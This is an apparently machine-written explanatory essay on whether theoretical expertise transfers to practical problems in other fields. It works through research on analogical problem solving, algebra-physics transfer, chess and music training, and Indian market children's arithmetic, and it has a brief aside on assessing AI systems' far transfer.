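# Whether theoretical expertise transfers to practical problem-solving in other domains

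## What does it mean to say that expertise transfers?

Transfer of learning is the effect that learning in one domain has on performance in another. Psychologists have disagreed about how far it extends since at least 1901, when Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth argued that transfer depends on how closely the training resembles the later task. People often assume that it extends much further, so that someone who has mastered the theory of one field can solve practical problems in a different one. They may expect a physicist, for example, to be able to solve the problems of running a hospital.

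The conclusion may be right in only some cases, and it may be right for a reason unrelated to the theory.

### The terms of the inference

Theoretical expertise is command of a field's concepts, laws and formal methods. People show it by explaining, deriving and predicting within that field. For example, a physics teacher can calculate how long a ball takes to fall from a roof and explain why a heavier ball would take the same time if there were no air resistance.

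A practical problem is a situation that someone wants to change, and an attempt to solve it is judged by its result in the world. For example, a correct account of water pressure may help someone repair a dripping tap, but the repair succeeds only if the dripping stops.

Work of this kind differs from study in several ways at once. Annenberg Learner's *Session 11* (2019), a text for teachers, lists contrasts that the psychologist Lauren Resnick drew in 1987: school relies more on mental work and abstract reasoning, while everyday settings rely more on tools and on reasoning tied to the situation. A National Academies volume on training adds stress, noise, unwritten rules and dealings with other people, and warns that someone can do well in training and still lack what the daily task requires. (Whether skill at such tasks, or know-how, is a kind of knowledge that no theory contains is a separate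 question, and a philosophical one.)

A domain is a set of problems that share facts, methods and standards of success. Baking bread is a domain because bakers deal with the same facts about yeast and heat, use much the same techniques, and roughly agree on what a good loaf is. The borders between domains are a matter of judgement, so bread and pastry could count as one domain or two.

Transfer is easy to see in languages, where someone who has learned Spanish usually picks up Italian faster. *Transfer of Knowledge* (Goldstone and Day, 2017) defines it as applying knowledge from one context to new, dissimilar problems where that knowledge would be useful. A broader 1992 definition by David Perkins and Gavriel Salomon, reproduced in the University of Delaware's *Definitions of Transfer*, also covers learning that undermines later performance. This negative transfer happens when a driver who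 grew up with traffic on the right looks the wrong way before crossing a London street. The broader definition suits this question better, because a theory can mislead someone in a new field as well as help them. Under either definition, transfer is a causal claim, so if a physicist succeeds in a hospital but would have done equally well without any physics, no transfer has taken place.

Many educational studies from 2003 to 2009 gave no conceptual definition of transfer, according to a review cited by Dinsmore (2014). Dinsmore thinks it unsurprising, then, that the findings conflict.

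### Near, far, and how to measure the distance

Near transfer is transfer between closely similar tasks, and far transfer is transfer between tasks that have little visibly in common. Gilbert and Kim (2026), in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, give moving from driving a car to driving a truck as an example of near transfer. Their example of an abstract link between remote subjects is ratio and subdivision, which appear in both mathematical symbols and musical rhythm. Alex Fradera (2017), in *No "far transfer"*, notes that learning to ride a BMX bicycle obviously helps with riding a racing bike, then asks whether it helps with a motorbike, a unicycle or a helicopter.

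Expertise makes knowledge more flexible, though mainly within its own field. In *The trouble with transfer*, a teacher's essay on the research, David Didau (2016) observes that experts apply what they know to new contexts more easily than novices do, but that an expert physicist has this advantage in other areas of physics, not in history.

A single scale from near to far leaves out many of the ways in which transfer can differ. Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argued that a century of dispute over far transfer had made little progress because researchers were comparing unlike things. One study might test people on new subject matter in the same classroom, while another might test them on the same subject matter months later in a different place. They therefore divided the distance into nine dimensions, three for content (what carries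 over) and six for context (where and when it must carry over).

Suppose a hospital asks a physicist with ten years of experience in fluid dynamics to shorten the waits in its emergency department.

| Dimension | What varies | The physicist in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | A fixed procedure, a way of representing problems, or a general principle | A principle: whatever flows in and does not flow out accumulates |
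| Performance change | Speed, accuracy or approach | Approach: she maps the movement of patients before proposing anything |
| Memory demands | Carrying out a step, recognising that it fits, or also recalling it without a hint | All three, since nobody tells her which part of physics matters |
| Knowledge domain | Distance between the subjects | Fluid physics to hospital management |
| Physical context | Distance between the places | Laboratory to emergency department |
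| Temporal context | Time since the learning | Up to ten years, and longer for her student courses |
| Functional context | Difference of purpose | Understanding a flow, then shortening a wait |
| Social context | Working alone or with others | A small research group, then nurses, doctors, porters and managers |
| Modality | Form of the material and the response | Equations on paper, then conversations, rotas and changes on the ward |

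Her case is far transfer on all six context rows, but the content rows are more mixed. According to *Brief Strategy Training in Aging*, a study of memory lessons for older adults, Barnett and Ceci proposed that transfer is most likely when a deep general principle is applied to a specific task, the two tasks make similar demands, and the new task requires little memory. The study itself found transfer of this favourable kind. Its trainees practised matching names to faces and then also improved at recalling names with occupations, while a control group did not.

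The physicist clearly meets the condition about principles. If ten patients arrive an hour and the staff can treat nine, the queue grows by one an hour, whatever the patients' illnesses. She fails the condition about similar demands, because her research never required her to persuade a consultant to change a rota. She also gets little help with memory.

A change of purpose and setting can be enough to prevent transfer, even when the knowledge domain stays almost the same. Didau describes street children who did complex arithmetic while selling goods but could not answer equivalent problems in a school format. More recently, Gilbert and Kim report, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) found that children's arithmetic skills may not transfer between applied and academic mathematics.

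Transfer can also be harder than the apparent distance between two domains suggests. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes pairs of domains that share vocabulary and professional setting but differ in their causes and feedback. An expert sees enough similarity between them to start reasoning as usual, but the reasoning is invalid. Hospital managers talk of flow, pressure and bottlenecks much as a physicist does, but patients, unlike water, may decide to come in when they hear that the queue is shorter.

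For these reasons, Barnett and Ceci thought it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. They judged the evidence for transfer to be substantial under some conditions, but said that researchers had not tested the critical conditions for many key questions. Detterman (1993) was more pessimistic, arguing that people hardly ever carry what they learn from one situation to another. Singley and Anderson (1989), in *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill*, also thought that people rarely learn things in school that apply directly to life and work, and argued that curricula should therefore be designed with transfer in mind.

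### Four reasons why the physicist might succeed

Suppose a physicist tries to shorten a hospital's waiting times, and they fall. Her theoretical knowledge may have applied to the problem, or a general method she learned in physics may have worked there too. She may also have been good at solving problems before she studied physics, or have learned hospital management unusually fast. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions.

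If the theory itself applied, her success should depend on the structure of the problem. She should do well with queues for beds and scanners, but no better than any other clever newcomer at finding out why nurses resign. Another test would be to spend an afternoon teaching the flow equation to an equally able lawyer. If the lawyer then did as well on the queues, the equation was the part of her physics that mattered, and the rest was not needed. Most theorists understand transfer this way. Scott Young, a writer who spent two years on the research, concludes that nearly every well-articulated theory of transfer is a theory of overlap, and that two skills reliably influence each other only where they share knowledge or procedures. But overlap between tasks may not be enough. As the National Academies point out in *How People Learn*, Thorndike's early version left out the learner altogether,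 including where people direct their attention and whether they extract the relevant principle.

Her advantage might instead come from a general method. Physicists learn to estimate a quantity before measuring it, to change one thing at a time, and to check a formula at its extremes. If such habits explained her advantage, it should extend to problems that don't involve flow, chemists with the same habits should share it, and the lawyer should not catch up after an afternoon on the flow equation. The claim needs to name the habit, because "physics trains the mind" is a much weaker claim. Young considers it demonstrably false that the mind is like a muscle that any hard exercise strengthens. He is more open to the idea that effort and persistence carry over, because concentrating is not a complex skill in the way that French is.

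Selection could also explain why people trained in one field succeed in another, since the field may attract people who were already able. Physics departments choose applicants who already do well at hard quantitative work. If what they bring to the hospital is general ability, the common factor that psychologists extract from scores on many different mental tests, it would have helped them there even if they had never studied fluids. Young summarises a related argument by the economist Bryan Caplan, that much of schooling lets people show they are clever, conforming and hard-working but does little to make them so.

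Comparing physicists with the general public cannot show whether training caused a difference between them, because the two groups differed before the training began. Random assignment addresses this problem. The trial behind Gilbert and Kim's analysis randomly assigned thirty American schools, with 2,870 first-grade pupils, to either three years or one year of a programme that builds reading through science and social studies. Fourteen months after the programme ended, the three-year group did better on state mathematics tests. Because the groups were formed at random, prior ability is not a good explanation for the gap.

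The trial also shows how hard it is to say what carried over. Gilbert and Kim estimate that about half of the gain in mathematics came through better reading, and the mathematics test consisted mostly of word problems. That half looks like reading skill applied to more reading, even though the test was in mathematics. The estimate needs stronger assumptions than the trial itself because reading scores were not randomly assigned, although they report that it holds up under high levels of hidden confounding. The participants were also young children, far from experts. Physics doctorates are not randomly assigned either, so for the hospital case the nearest substitutes for random assignment are ability tests from before the training, or a comparison of applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff.

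Fast learning leaves no trace in a test that people sit once, alone and without help. John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz (1999), in *Rethinking Transfer*, objected to exactly that kind of test and proposed looking at preparation for future learning instead. In slides for a talk, Schwartz illustrates the alternative with a question about what causes the seasons: one assessment demands the explanation on the spot, and the other allows a day to learn it. Young suggests a measure that would suit the hospital. Let a newcomer without the earlier training need time T₀ to reach a fixed standard in the new field, and let the trained person need T₁. The saving is

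(T₀ − T₁) / T₀.

If a comparable newcomer needs twenty weeks to become competent at hospital scheduling and the physicist needs fifteen, she learns it in 25 per cent less time, even if neither knew anything useful at the start. Medicine may offer a real example. According to Young's account of Vimla Patel's work on medical thinking, doctors seldom use basic science in clinical practice, but it helps them make sense of clinical knowledge as they learn it.

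Selection can also bias this comparison. Able people tend to learn quickly regardless of what they studied before, so the newcomer must be as able as the physicist was before her training. Otherwise, a 25 per cent saving could be due entirely to the physicist's earlier ability rather than to her training.

The distinction matters more for some decisions than others. A hospital that hires a physicist to reduce waiting times doesn't need to know whether selection or transfer explains her success. It does need to know before paying for its managers to study physics, because the course is wasted if the explanation is selection. If she succeeded because she learns fast, her opinion deserves far more weight after a year on the wards than on her first day.

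### Two versions about AI

The inference has two versions that concern AI. In one, an expert in machine learning theory judges which parts of other people's work AI will take over, a question that is partly about fields such as nursing or accountancy, in which the expert has no training. In the other, the expert is an AI system that excels at mathematics or physics, and people expect it to do well at practical work too. *Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC)* (2026) proposes grading such systems on Barnett and Ceci's range from near to far and recording how quickly performance falls as the distance grows, but it does not report results. Selection takes a different form with an AI system, because its developers may have trained it on the practical domain as well as on the theory. If they did, its success at the practical work would not be evidence that the theory had carried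 over.

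## When do people recognise that a theory they know applies to a new problem?

A physicist in a hospital can use the flow equation only if she thinks of it. Psychologists who study reasoning by analogy, in which someone uses a familiar case to solve an unfamiliar one, divide the process into steps. She must first recall the relevant knowledge, then map it onto the new case by finding a counterpart for each part of the old one, such as patients for water and treatment rooms for the pipe. Finally, she must adapt it, because the match is rarely perfect. For example, she may need to account for a ward having fewer nurses at night, while the width of a pipe stays the same.

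People can fail at any of these steps, but they seem to fail most often at recall. The best-known evidence for this comes from a puzzle about a tumour.

### The tumour and the fortress

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue it passes through, while a weaker ray would harm neither. How can a doctor use the rays to destroy the tumour without destroying the healthy tissue?

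One good answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour, where their effects add up. Only two of Duncker's 42 subjects thought of this, and both needed prompting.

Before they saw the tumour problem, some of Gick and Holyoak's students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, all mined so that small groups can pass safely but the whole army would set off the mines. The general splits his army, sends one group down each road, and the groups arrive together. The fortress corresponds to the tumour, the army to the rays, and the solution is the same.

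| What the students had | Proposed converging rays |
|---|---|
| No story | 8% of 50 |
| The story to refer to, and a hint to use it | 76% of 47 |
| The story memorised along with two irrelevant ones, and a hint | 92% of 12 |
| The story memorised along with two irrelevant ones, no hint | 20% of 15 |
| The story alone, memorised, no hint | 41% of 17 |

(The percentages include incomplete versions of the answer.)

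The comparison between 92 and 20 per cent isolates the step of recalling a relevant story. Both groups had memorised the same three stories and remembered the general's about equally well, reproducing on average about 32 and 34 of its 43 points. The hint said only that one of the stories might help, without naming it. Almost everyone who received it found the right story and worked out the answer, so they were able to map and adapt the story. Most of the others remembered the same story but did not think to use it. These groups were small, but Bauernschmidt replicated the advantage of a hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, a thesis at Purdue University.

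A hint also helps more in the laboratory than it would in a hospital. Students with three stories in mind can try each in turn, as Gick and Holyoak acknowledged, but in everyday life almost anything in memory might be the useful analogy. A colleague who tells the physicist that her work on fluids is relevant has already done much of the task by identifying which knowledge to use.

People are more likely to recognise that something they know applies to a new problem when the problem is in the same subject. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), beginners in statistics and computer programming often use one example problem as a guide to another. Without prompting, they do this far less often when the two problems come from different domains and look different.

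Some psychologists have objected that memorising a stranger's story is unlike recalling something from one's own life (see Gentner's *Analogy*, 2025, for the history of this dispute). Blanchette and Dunbar (2000) found that people produced many more analogies when they had to persuade someone than when they had a memory task, but they may have invented those analogies rather than recalled them. Trench and Minervino (2015) therefore used popular films, such as *Jurassic Park*, that their participants had already seen. They asked for a persuasive analogy to a new situation that matched the plot of one of the films. 70 per cent used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 per cent when only the underlying structure matched. So people do recall analogies from their own experience that share only an underlying structure, but surface resemblance more than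 doubles the rate.

Whether people meet the problem or the theory first may also matter. Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people used a clue without being told it was relevant when they met it after leaving a problem unsolved. That might help a physicist who has puzzled over hospital queues for a month and then reopens a textbook on fluids. But in an earlier study by Gick and Holyoak, 35 per cent of the 20 students who worked on the tumour problem before reading the story about the general found the answer without a hint, no more than among students who read the story first.

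Recalling the right case does not guarantee a solution. In one version of the story, the general splits his army for a parade so that every region can see it. The solution is worded almost identically, but its purpose no longer corresponds to destroying a tumour, and only 49 per cent of students given this version and a hint proposed converging rays. In another version, the general finds a single unguarded road. One student correctly matched the fortress to the tumour and the mined roads to the healthy tissue, and concluded that the doctor needed one safe route. She could not adapt the story further because she could not think of a route through the body that avoided tissue, though other students suggested the oesophagus.

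People can also have trouble applying a mathematical procedure to a new problem. *Analogical Learning and Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2013) describes an experiment by Novick and Holyoak (1991) in which people knew how a story corresponded to a mathematics problem but still often had trouble applying the story's procedure, which was to find a lowest common multiple.

An analogy can also mislead. Of the students who read a version in which the general dug a tunnel under the mines, 80 per cent suggested operating on the patient or inserting a tube, compared with 43 per cent across the other groups, although the problem ruled out an operation. Even the helpful story roughly halved the number of other solutions students proposed, compared with students who had read nothing.

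### What a second example adds

If recall is the weak step, teaching the general principle alongside a single example does not seem to fix it. In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) gave students one story with a statement of its principle, a diagram, or instructions to summarise it. None of these had much success, according to the paper's abstract as reproduced on CAUSEweb, a site for statistics teachers.

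Two stories worked better than one. When students described what two analogous stories had in common, they often arrived at a schema, an outline of the problem and its solution that leaves out details such as the generals and the rays. Here the schema might be "if one large force would do damage on the way, send small forces along several routes and let them meet." The better a student's schema, the more likely they were to solve the new problem. The statements and diagrams that had failed with one story were very helpful with two.

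This result fits poorly with the view that a theorist's advantage lies in knowing general principles. Even with the principle stated for them, the students who had only one story seem to have needed a second case to show them which details could change.

Comparing cases also helps with practical skills. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, taught negotiation to novices and found that those who compared two cases did markedly better than those who studied the same two separately. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison the best-established way to promote this kind of transfer, and note that learners often study cases one at a time.

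### From algebra to physics, but not back

Learning a theory takes much longer than reading the general's story, which takes a minute. Bassok and Holyoak (1989), in *Interdomain Transfer Between Isomorphic Topics in Algebra and Physics*, tested transfer between arithmetic progressions (sequences that rise by the same amount at each step) and motion in a straight line with constant acceleration. Schools teach both topics in detail. The topics use the same mathematics, but teachers and textbooks rarely mention the connection.

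In one of the algebra problems, a boy receives 50 cents a week from his sixth birthday, and his allowance rises by 25 cents on each later birthday. By his fifteenth birthday, it has risen nine times, so he receives 50 + 9 × 25 = 275 cents a week. In the matching physics problem, a train is travelling at 30 metres per second at the beginning of the third second of its journey and gains 5 metres per second every second. By the end of the ninth second, it has accelerated for seven seconds, so its speed is 30 + 7 × 5 = 65 metres per second.

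| | Allowance | Train |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 50 cents | 30 m/s |
| Increase at each step | 25 cents | 5 m/s |
| Number of increases | 9 | 7 |
| Final value | 275 cents | 65 m/s |
| Formula | aₙ = a₁ + (n − 1)d | v_f = v_i + at |

The topics also match when a problem asks for a total, because in both the total is the average multiplied by the number of terms. A mechanic cutting nine rods that increase evenly from 6 to 10 feet needs 72 feet of metal, since the average length is 8 feet. A jet that accelerates steadily, covering 25 metres in its first second and 375 in its eighth, averages 200 metres a second and covers 1,600 metres in the eight seconds.

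Bassok and Holyoak began with a pilot study in a school, where one class had learned the algebra and another the physics. The algebra students applied their method to 72 per cent of new algebra problems and to 72 per cent of the physics problems, which they had never studied. The physics students applied theirs to every physics problem and to none of the algebra problems.

The two classes might have differed in other ways, so Bassok and Holyoak repeated the study with random assignment. Experiment 1 had only 12 students, all from an accelerated science programme. Six studied the algebra chapter and six the physics chapter, and each continued until they could solve every test problem. The next day they tried problems from the other subject, which the experimenters presented as a pretest for a new chapter. The algebra group used its formulas on 13 of 18 physics problems. The physics group used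 its formulas on 2 of 18 algebra problems, and the same student solved both. With only six students in each group, these rates are rough, but the gap is large and in the same direction as in the pilot.

Both groups scored 94 per cent on the unfamiliar subject, so Bassok and Holyoak would have missed the difference between them if they had counted only correct answers. The physics students solved the algebra problems by using methods they already knew, such as adding the increases one at a time, which took longer. They averaged 3.89 minutes on the problem about the rods, while the algebra students averaged 2.07 minutes on the matching physics problem.

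The students talked aloud as they worked. Those who had learned algebra treated the problem about the accelerating train as another arithmetic progression and showed no sign of finding it unfamiliar. One of them put n = 7 into the algebra formula and got 60 metres per second instead of 65. In the formula, n is the number of values, and seven seconds of acceleration give eight values of speed, including the one at the start. Bassok and Holyoak treated such miscounts as slips and marked the answers correct. The student had recalled the right formula and mapped it to the problem, but made a small error in adapting it.

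The one physics student who made the connection did so with effort. The growth of a tree reminded her of acceleration, so she compared its first diameter to "the beginning speed", but said she had no proof that the formula would apply. On the next problem, she called the equivalent quantity "the first amount". She seemed to be working out for herself the general version that the algebra students had learned from their chapter.

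Bassok and Holyoak attribute the difference to what students learn about when to use a formula. An algebra student learns something like "if a word problem mentions a quantity that rises steadily, try this". They call this condition content-free because it applies equally to wages, trees and trains. A physics student learns to check for a moving body, a straight line and constant acceleration. That condition is content-bound, and physics teachers have good reason to insist on it. Units carry meaning in physics. Multiplying metres per second squared by seconds gives metres per second, and nothing in a problem about a boy's allowance corresponds to that.

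People can fail to use a method they know, even within one subject, because they believe it doesn't apply. Bassok and Holyoak cite Schoenfeld (1985), who found that students who could reason deductively in geometry proofs did not do so when they had to construct figures, because they believed that construction called for trial and error.

Experiment 2 tested two other possible explanations, that motion problems are hard to learn from and that the algebra students had benefited from more varied examples. This time 22 college students, weaker at mathematics, learned the algebra formulas with examples about only money, only people, or only motion. Students who had studied money or people examples applied the formulas to 75 per cent of the motion problems, while those who had studied motion examples applied them to 85 per cent of the money or people problems. Motion examples therefore did not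 prevent transfer when they were taught as algebra.

The students needed only one type of example, whereas readers of the general's story had needed two. Bassok and Holyoak suggest that years of school maths had already taught the students that a word problem's story hardly matters. That is plausible, but the result comes from a self-selected group, because only 22 of the 89 students on the course attended all four sessions.

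In Experiment 3, reading about motion made algebra students less likely to see that the algebra applied to motion problems. Before trying the problems, some students read five pages on the concepts of accelerated motion, with no formulas. They used the algebra on 35 per cent of the problems, compared with 59 per cent among students who had read a general introduction to physics or only a short paragraph. Only 4 of the 12 who read about motion used the algebra at all, compared with 16 of the 20 others. Learning about the new field had made the old knowledge seem less relevant. If the same holds at work, a physicist who spends her first month learning how hospital managers talk about queues may become less likely to think of applying what she knows about flow.

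These experiments don't show whether a hint would have been enough, because nobody told the physics students that their formulas might help. All the problems came from textbooks or resembled textbook problems, and Bassok and Holyoak cite evidence that people do not readily apply such methods to realistic problems, where no keyword indicates which equation to use. The participants were also beginners with a few hours of instruction, and an expert might be able to apply the same formula more flexibly.

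### How experts sort problems in their own field

Experts see problems in their own subject differently from novices. *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981) compared how people with more and less training in physics group its problems. According to *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems* (Wolf, 2012), the study found that novices sort by surface features, such as inclines or pendulums, while experts sort by underlying principles, such as energy conservation or Newton's second law.

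Suppose there are three physics problems: a block resting on a rough slope, a block sliding down a smooth slope, and a swinging pendulum. A novice would probably group the two slopes together. An expert would group the sliding block with the pendulum, because the same equation gives the speed at the bottom of each. For an object that starts from rest and descends a height h, mgh = ½mv², so v = √(2gh), whatever path it takes. *Teaching the science of learning* illustrates the finding with a similar trio, in which two problems look alike but a different two both rely on energy conservation.

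The contrast between novices and experts is probably less sharp than this suggests. Bassok and Holyoak point out that even the novices in the 1981 study recognised a common structure across a fairly broad range of problems. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh gave sorting tasks to three classes and report findings that differ from those of the 1981 study.

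Gentner writes that as people gain expertise in a domain, they get better at recalling cases that share only an underlying structure with the current problem, perhaps because the domain's technical terms help them store that structure. But an expert's ability to sort mechanics problems by principle doesn't show whether she would recognise that a hospital queue has the same structure as a leaking tank.

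People seem to transfer what they know to problems they themselves see as similar. *Learner Perceived Similarity and Transfer*, by Kaminske, describes two experiments by Menendez (2026), who taught people about metamorphosis using ladybirds and also had them group pictures of animals. The closer someone had placed an animal to the ladybird, the more readily they extended metamorphosis to it. People's groups often differed from biological classification. For example, shrimps were placed with aquatic animals rather than with other arthropods. A physicist new to hospitals may likewise sort hospital problems as a novice would, despite sorting physics problems as an expert.

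### Why statistics carried over and logic did not

Cheng and colleagues (1986), as Bassok and Holyoak report, found that purely formal training in propositional logic, the logic of "if", "and", "or" and "not", did little to help people with unfamiliar inference problems. If content-free rules transferred best, formal logic should have transferred better than almost anything. When the training included a few example problems, people could apply the rules to new problems with the same form and different content.

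Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) had more success with statistics. According to Bassok and Holyoak, instruction in basic statistical principles transferred to problems with different surface features.

The difference may well have arisen because students could tell where the statistical principles applied. Abstraction alone cannot explain it, since both subjects are abstract. One statistical principle is that small samples vary more than large ones, and someone who has judged a restaurant after one meal can see fairly easily that one meal is a small sample. It is harder to see where a rule of logic applies. From "if P then Q" and "not Q" it follows that "not P", but few people talk in that form. To apply this rule to "Nobody gets in without a badge", a student must first restate the sentence as "if someone got in, they had a badge", and drills with P and Q give no practice in doing that.

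The logic training that worked fits this explanation, because Cheng and colleagues added examples to the rules. Stating a principle likewise helped Gick and Holyoak's students once they had two stories to go with it. A hospital that wants its managers to use the flow equation would therefore do better to teach it with the examples of a supermarket checkout and a traffic jam than to teach the equation alone.

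## How much carries over, and is it the training or the person?

The students who read about the general or learned the algebra had one idea to carry over, but years in a demanding field might improve a person's memory or reasoning in general. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) report that chess players score half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of general cognitive ability, so the average player outscores about 69 per cent of non-players. Stronger players also tend to score higher than weaker ones.

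Selection could explain this as easily as training, so the useful evidence comes from experiments that teach chess to some children and not to others.

### Chess, music and memory training

Sala and Gobet ran three meta-analyses of such experiments, covering training in chess, music and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind briefly while using it). They looked at children and young adolescents, who should benefit most from any general effect of training because their abilities are still developing. The outcomes were tests of cognitive skills and school subjects.

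| Training | All studies | Compared with children who got nothing extra | Compared with children who did another activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | – | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The figures are in standard deviations. An effect of 0.34 would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd, which is worth having. But children who start something new may try harder on the tests afterwards because they are excited, or because adults expect them to improve. If the comparison group also starts something new, such as a sport, both groups have this advantage. The benefits of music and memory training nearly vanish in studies that do this. Only one chess study made this kind of comparison.

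Memory training improved children's performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations, even compared with a control group that had its own activity. Sala and Gobet conclude that more able people are more likely to take up chess and music and to excel at them, and that the lessons do little to improve ability. They suggest that funders consider no longer paying for this kind of research.

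Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, argue that this was premature, at least for music. They reanalysed a larger meta-analysis that Sala and Gobet published in 2020, which covered 54 studies and almost 7,000 children. That meta-analysis found an overall effect of 0.184, which fell to 0.056 in studies whose control group did another activity.

Bigand and Tillmann's main objection is that in some studies the control children practised hearing and manipulating the sounds in words, and then both groups took a test of exactly that. The control children needed only near transfer to do well, while the music students needed far transfer. If the two groups tied, the analysis would record an effect of zero, even if both had improved a great deal. Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 such comparisons. They then dropped studies that had not tested the children beforehand, along with seven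 results that distorted the average, and found an effect of 0.234. That would move an average child to about the 59th percentile. Two other recent meta-analyses give 0.26 and 0.28.

The objection is good, but it doesn't establish that music lessons caused the improvement. The figure of 0.234 still includes studies whose control groups did nothing extra. Bigand and Tillmann report that the type of control group no longer made a significant difference (p = 0.16), but a real difference could easily go undetected in data like these. They say only that a causal interpretation can't be rejected. The benefit of music lessons for other skills is probably between zero and a quarter of a standard deviation. A few hours of music a week is also very different training from a doctorate in physics.

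### Market sellers and schoolchildren

Arithmetic is a better comparison for theory than chess is, because schools teach it as a general method that should work on anything countable. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 children from nearby schools with no selling experience.

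The researchers first posed as customers and bought awkward quantities. A buyer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, then pay with a 200-rupee note. The child has to work out that the potatoes cost 16 rupees and the onions 21, add them to get 37, and give 163 in change. In the first two surveys, at least 95 per cent of the children got each sale right by their second try, almost always doing the arithmetic in their heads.

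The same children did badly at school arithmetic. In Delhi, only 15 per cent could divide a three-digit number by a single digit on a standard written test, compared with 56 per cent of the schoolchildren. The schoolchildren had the opposite trouble, as a later survey in Delhi showed most clearly. (The last row of the table comes from the earlier Delhi survey.)

| Task | Working children | Schoolchildren |
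|---|---|---|
| A sale, real for the workers and pretend for the schoolchildren | 85% | 10% |
| Abstract subtraction and division, read aloud | 45% | 59% |
| A word problem about shopping, no paper, first attempt | 36% | 1% |
| The same problem, by the second attempt, with a hint | 50% | 5% |
| Imaginary sales, paper allowed | 76% | 96% |

Banerjee and colleagues gave working children and schoolchildren a word problem about a boy who takes 200 rupees to market, buys two vegetables and wants to know how much money he has left. They chose it because both groups would find it familiar, the schoolchildren from school exercises and the working children from their jobs. Over a third of the working children solved it at the first attempt, compared with almost none of the schoolchildren.

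Schoolchildren can apply arithmetic to shopping, but usually not under the conditions in which a seller needs it. With paper and unlimited time, they solved nearly all the problems about imaginary sales, and did better than the children who sold for a living. But their methods were slow. Many worked out 24 × 8 by adding 24 eight times, or even by counting tally marks. In the later pretend market, they had no paper and limited time, as a stallholder would, and nine in ten failed.

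The working children's failure also needs some qualification, because the written test asked for long division, whereas selling potatoes and onions takes only multiplication, addition and subtraction. When the researchers randomly gave working children the same numbers in either an abstract or a concrete problem, they solved 64 per cent of the abstract ones and 72 per cent of the concrete ones, a real but much smaller difference. The subtraction results are harder to explain this way, since nearly all the Kolkata children handled their sales correctly but only 54 per cent passed the written test of two-digit subtraction.

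Hints didn't help the children, although the readers of the general's story had improved enormously when told that a story might be useful. Banerjee and colleagues suggested to some working children that they imagine an abstract problem as a market sale, and to others that they round the numbers. Neither hint made a detectable difference. Hints about rounding and breaking up the problem didn't help the schoolchildren any more than a second try did. So failing to think of the right method can't be the whole explanation. The children may not have known how to restate "67 − 38" as a sale, or they may have fallen back on a half-learned school procedure, which is the explanation Banerjee and colleagues favour.

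Selection doesn't seem to explain much here. The working children did about as well on the standard test as other children in their regions, so the markets had probably not attracted children who were already better at math. Among the working children, those still at school were almost twice as good at abstract problems as those who had left, but no better at the shopping problem. However, the researchers did not assign anyone to a market or a school, and the schoolchildren had on average completed an extra grade.

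### When reading helped with mathematics

The trial of the reading programme in thirty American schools gave a more encouraging result. Gilbert and Kim estimate that the three-year programme raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by 0.14 standard deviations, about the same as its effect on third-grade reading (0.13). If anything, the comparison was biased against the programme, because its schools started about 0.23 standard deviations behind the others in both subjects.

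Their estimate that about half of this gain came through reading comes from multiplying the programme's effect on reading by the association between reading and later mathematics:

0.126 × 0.56 ≈ 0.07.

The other half might have come from something the study did not measure, such as better problem-solving. Children in the programme also became more engaged in reading, but this explained practically none of the gain in mathematics.

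The word problems in the mathematics test show how reading could help. In one, a cafeteria manager orders 1,251 cartons of milk on Monday, 879 more than on Thursday, and the child must work out how many he ordered on Thursday. A child who reads carefully will subtract and get 372, rather than add because the problem contains the word "more". Gilbert and Kim also cite a 2024 trial by Fuchs and colleagues, in which teaching reading comprehension improved word-problem solving by about half a standard deviation.

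These results fit the Indian ones. Reading helped when part of the new task was reading, and school arithmetic helped when the new task allowed school methods. Similarly, mathematics may help a physicist in a hospital with the work that can be done on paper, but not with the rest.

### What years of theory do to reasoning

A defender of theoretical training might reply that physics, unlike reading programmes and chess lessons, teaches people to reason. *Learning and Scientific Reasoning* (Bao and colleagues, 2009) compared students in China and the United States who were about to begin university courses in science and engineering. The Chinese students had taken physics every year from the eighth to the twelfth grade, while most of the Americans had studied far less.

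The Chinese students averaged about 86 per cent on a test of basic mechanics, and the Americans about 49. Both groups averaged about 75 per cent on a test of general scientific reasoning, which covers proportions, probability and the control of variables (changing one thing at a time). That last habit might have explained the physicist's success in the hospital, but years of extra physics do not seem to have strengthened it.

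The study compares two countries that differ in many ways besides their physics lessons, so some other difference could have hidden a benefit from the lessons. Bao and colleagues think the way schools teach science matters more for reasoning than how much of it they teach, though they did not compare teaching methods directly. School physics may also differ from doing research. A student who solves a thousand textbook problems practises choosing formulas, but may never have to design an experiment or find out why one failed.

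Graduate training comes closer to real expertise. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, tested graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry near the start of their training and again two years later. The questions covered both scientific studies and everyday life. The psychology students improved greatly at statistical and methodological reasoning, the medical students improved less, and the law and chemistry students hardly changed. The psychology, medical and law students all improved at working out what follows from an "if" statement, but the chemistry students did not.

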